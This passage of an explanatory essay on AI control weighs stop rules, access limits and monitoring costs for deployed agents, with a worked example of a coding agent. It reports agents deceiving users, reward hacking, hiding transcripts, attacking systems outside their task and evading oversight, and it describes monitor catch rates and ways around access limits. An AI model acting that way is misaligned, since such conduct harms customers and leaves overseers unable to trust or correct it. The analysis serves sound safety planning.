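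Advocates of stopping at the first catch can cite the same incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collects cases in which agents exceeded their instructions or deceived users. As of June 2026, none of these agents had taken effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. If later models hide their actions better, a developer that ignores a clear catch today may never get such good evidence again.

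Stopping is also least disruptive early on. A developer that halts a research model loses some weeks of work, but it would lose far more by halting a model that hospitals and banks rely on. However, a rule that stops a model for every small violation will quickly lose support, and people may then ignore it when it matters. The two camps could therefore agree on a rule that tolerates ordinary cheating but requires a stop when an agent crosses a serious boundary, even if no harm results.

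### Limiting access beforehand

Both defenses depend on noticing a problem in time. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that the intrusion into Hugging Face ended on July 13, six days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity. If the harm had been irreversible, even a perfect stop rule would have been triggered too late to prevent it.

Harm can also build up without any single event that would trigger a stop. Hindustan Times gives the example of an AI system whose performance slowly drifts while people monitor it less and less closely. In Carlsmith's series of separate escapes, harm builds up the same way. In such cases, the developer has to limit a model's access before anything goes wrong.

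Partial limits on internet access may not be enough. When OpenAI tightened its internet restrictions after July, it kept some connections for measurements, logs and authentication. It then had AI agents search for weaknesses. Business Standard reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still gave models limited internet access. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities, but in October it cut off internet access for its frontier training anyway.

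Developers also limit what customers can do with a model. Anthropic judged that its 2025 models couldn't meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but it can't give the same assurance about today's models. NDTV's *Anthropic Says It Blocked AI Misuse After Its Whistleblower's Safety Warning* reports that newer models such as Claude Fable 5 therefore restrict a wide range of biological questions whose answers have both peaceful and dangerous uses. Banning a customer afterward would do little good if they had already learned how to make a weapon.

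These restrictions also affect honest researchers. NDTV describes a blocked request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic said such research could help with vaccines and treatments but also make the virus more dangerous. The possible harm justifies far more false alarms than users would accept from a spam filter.

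### Does tolerated cheating lead to worse?

OpenAI's August investigation found a link between cheating and serious attempts, which have so far looked like separate problems that a developer can handle with separate defenses. ITPro reports that cheating by the main model behind the July breach got worse because success in earlier training runs had reinforced it.

Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined how OpenAI graded the July test. According to Financiarul, an agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing grade whether it admitted this or got caught cheating, so cheating couldn't lower its grade.

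Suppose a cheat goes unnoticed 20% of the time and then gets a full reward of 1, while an honest failure gets 0. Without a penalty, cheating gets 0.2 on average. A penalty of f for getting caught lowers that average to 0.2 − 0.8f, so any penalty above 0.25 makes cheating worse than honest failure. Instead of a penalty, a reward of 0.3 for admitting failure would also make honesty the better choice, but it might teach the agent to give up too easily. A penalty gives the agent more reason to hide its cheating.

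Two experiments suggest that models that learn to cheat in one setting can carry the habit into others. In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, models trained on examples of cheating that did little harm also cheated in tests where this required serious harm and evading oversight. The researchers caution that the models may have known they were being tested. Financiarul describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model that repeatedly earned rewards by using known loopholes became more willing to break rules in new simulations. In one cybersecurity exercise, it attacked systems outside its task to get the answers.

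Both results concern cheating during training. A finished model's weights don't change when it cheats on a customer's task, so tolerating that cheating doesn't strengthen the habit unless the developer later trains a model on the record of the task. A developer can therefore tolerate some cheating in everyday use while trying to eliminate rewards for it in training. Eliminating those rewards is difficult because companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and rely on other AI models to monitor them.

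Tolerated cheating can also hide a serious attempt, even if it doesn't cause one. Suppose a monitor correctly raises 1,000 alarms a month about agents breaking rules, and 999 are for ordinary cheats while one is for the start of something worse. Reviewers will learn to expect a cheat, and may treat the serious alarm as another one. If better training reduced the cheats to nine, one alarm in ten would be serious. Reducing cheating therefore makes serious attempts easier to notice, in addition to preventing the harm the cheats do themselves.

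Cheating agents may also have a reason to hide evidence. ITPro reports that the July agents tried to cover up their transcripts because they believed it would help their test scores. This could look to a monitor much like an agent concealing a plan to do serious harm.

### A coding agent with a million tasks a month

Suppose a company sells a coding agent that carries out a million tasks a month for its customers. As in earlier examples, an AI review costs ten cents and a human review costs $100. All the figures are illustrative.

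The agent cheats on 1% of tasks, and each missed cheat costs a customer $20 to repair. An automatic check that costs two cents a task catches 80% of cheats, which leaves 2,000 misses a month, or $40,000 in repairs. A stricter check would halve the misses and save $20,000, but it would cost another $40,000, so the company accepts the remaining misses. To test the estimate of 2,000 misses, an AI reviewer rechecks a random 5% of the tasks that pass. It should find about 100 cheats if it recognizes them all. The company also keeps the cheats it catches out of the data for training its next model.

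One task in 10,000 is misuse by a customer. People review the 500 tasks that look most suspicious, which include 90 of the 100 cases of misuse, and the company bans the customers responsible for those 90. The agent refuses any request that could help someone cause mass deaths.

About 100,000 tasks need access to outside systems. An AI monitor reads the record of each one as it runs, and people review its 200 or so alarms. Together they catch 95% of unauthorized actions in time, and the rest do some harm. The company halts every copy with outside access after the first confirmed catch, so there is a 5% chance that harm comes before the halt. If the company restarts the copies three times in a year, it faces that risk four times, and its total chance of harm is about 19%. The company can accept this only if the damage is likely to be repairable and it is willing to pay for the repairs.

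The company caps the risk of irreversible harm at 1% over the model's whole period of use. The agent can prepare an irreversible step, such as deleting the last copy of a database, but it never has permission to take one. An engineer has to review the step and carry it out, which happens in 1,000 tasks a month. The company estimates a 1% chance that the agent can get around this limit, either through a software flaw or by fooling the engineers. If it can, monitoring catches 90% of attempts, and the company stops using the model everywhere after the first catch. Even if the model is certain to try, the risk of irreversible harm is 1% × 10%, or 0.1%.

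| Kind of failure | Accepted loss | Catch rate | Audit share | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 2,000 missed cheats a month | 80% | AI rechecks a random 5% of tasks that pass | Replace the model if the rate doubles |
| Misuse by customers | Ten missed cases a month | 90% | People review 0.05% of tasks | Ban the customer and keep the model running |
| Unauthorized outside actions | 5% chance of harm before each stop | 95% | AI reviews every task with outside access, and people review every alarm | Halt all copies with outside access until somebody fixes the cause |
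| Irreversible harm | 1% chance over the whole period of use | 90% if the access limit fails | Engineers review every irreversible step, in 0.1% of tasks | Stop every copy for good |

Together, the checks cost about $205,000 a month, or roughly 20 cents per task. Almost half of that goes to the 1,000 tasks that involve an irreversible step.

The company will be wrong about some of these figures, but most mistakes would leave the plan standing.

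| If the company is wrong about this | The result is |
|---|---|
| The agent cheats twice as often | Another $40,000 a month in repairs, which the rechecks would reveal |
| Reviewers catch only half of all misuse | 50 missed cases a month instead of ten |
| Monitoring misses 23% of unauthorized actions, as in AISI's harder test | A 23% chance of harm before each stop instead of 5% |
| Monitoring misses every attempt at irreversible harm | A 1% risk instead of 0.1%, just at the cap |
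| The agent can get around the access limit | A 10% risk instead of 0.1%, ten times the cap |

The plan depends most on its assumption about access. If the limit has only a 1% chance of failing, the risk of irreversible harm stays within the cap however wrong the company is about monitoring. If the limit is certain to fail, staying within the cap would require a monitor that catches 99% of attempts and people who always honor the stop.

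With the planned monitoring, the company can accept up to a 10% chance that the limit fails. The weaknesses that OpenAI found in its own services suggest that a company with many outside connections shouldn't assume the chance is that low. But 900,000 of the million tasks don't need outside access, so the company can cut the connections for those. It can run the other 100,000 on separate computers that hold no customer data and no passwords to anything the company couldn't restore.
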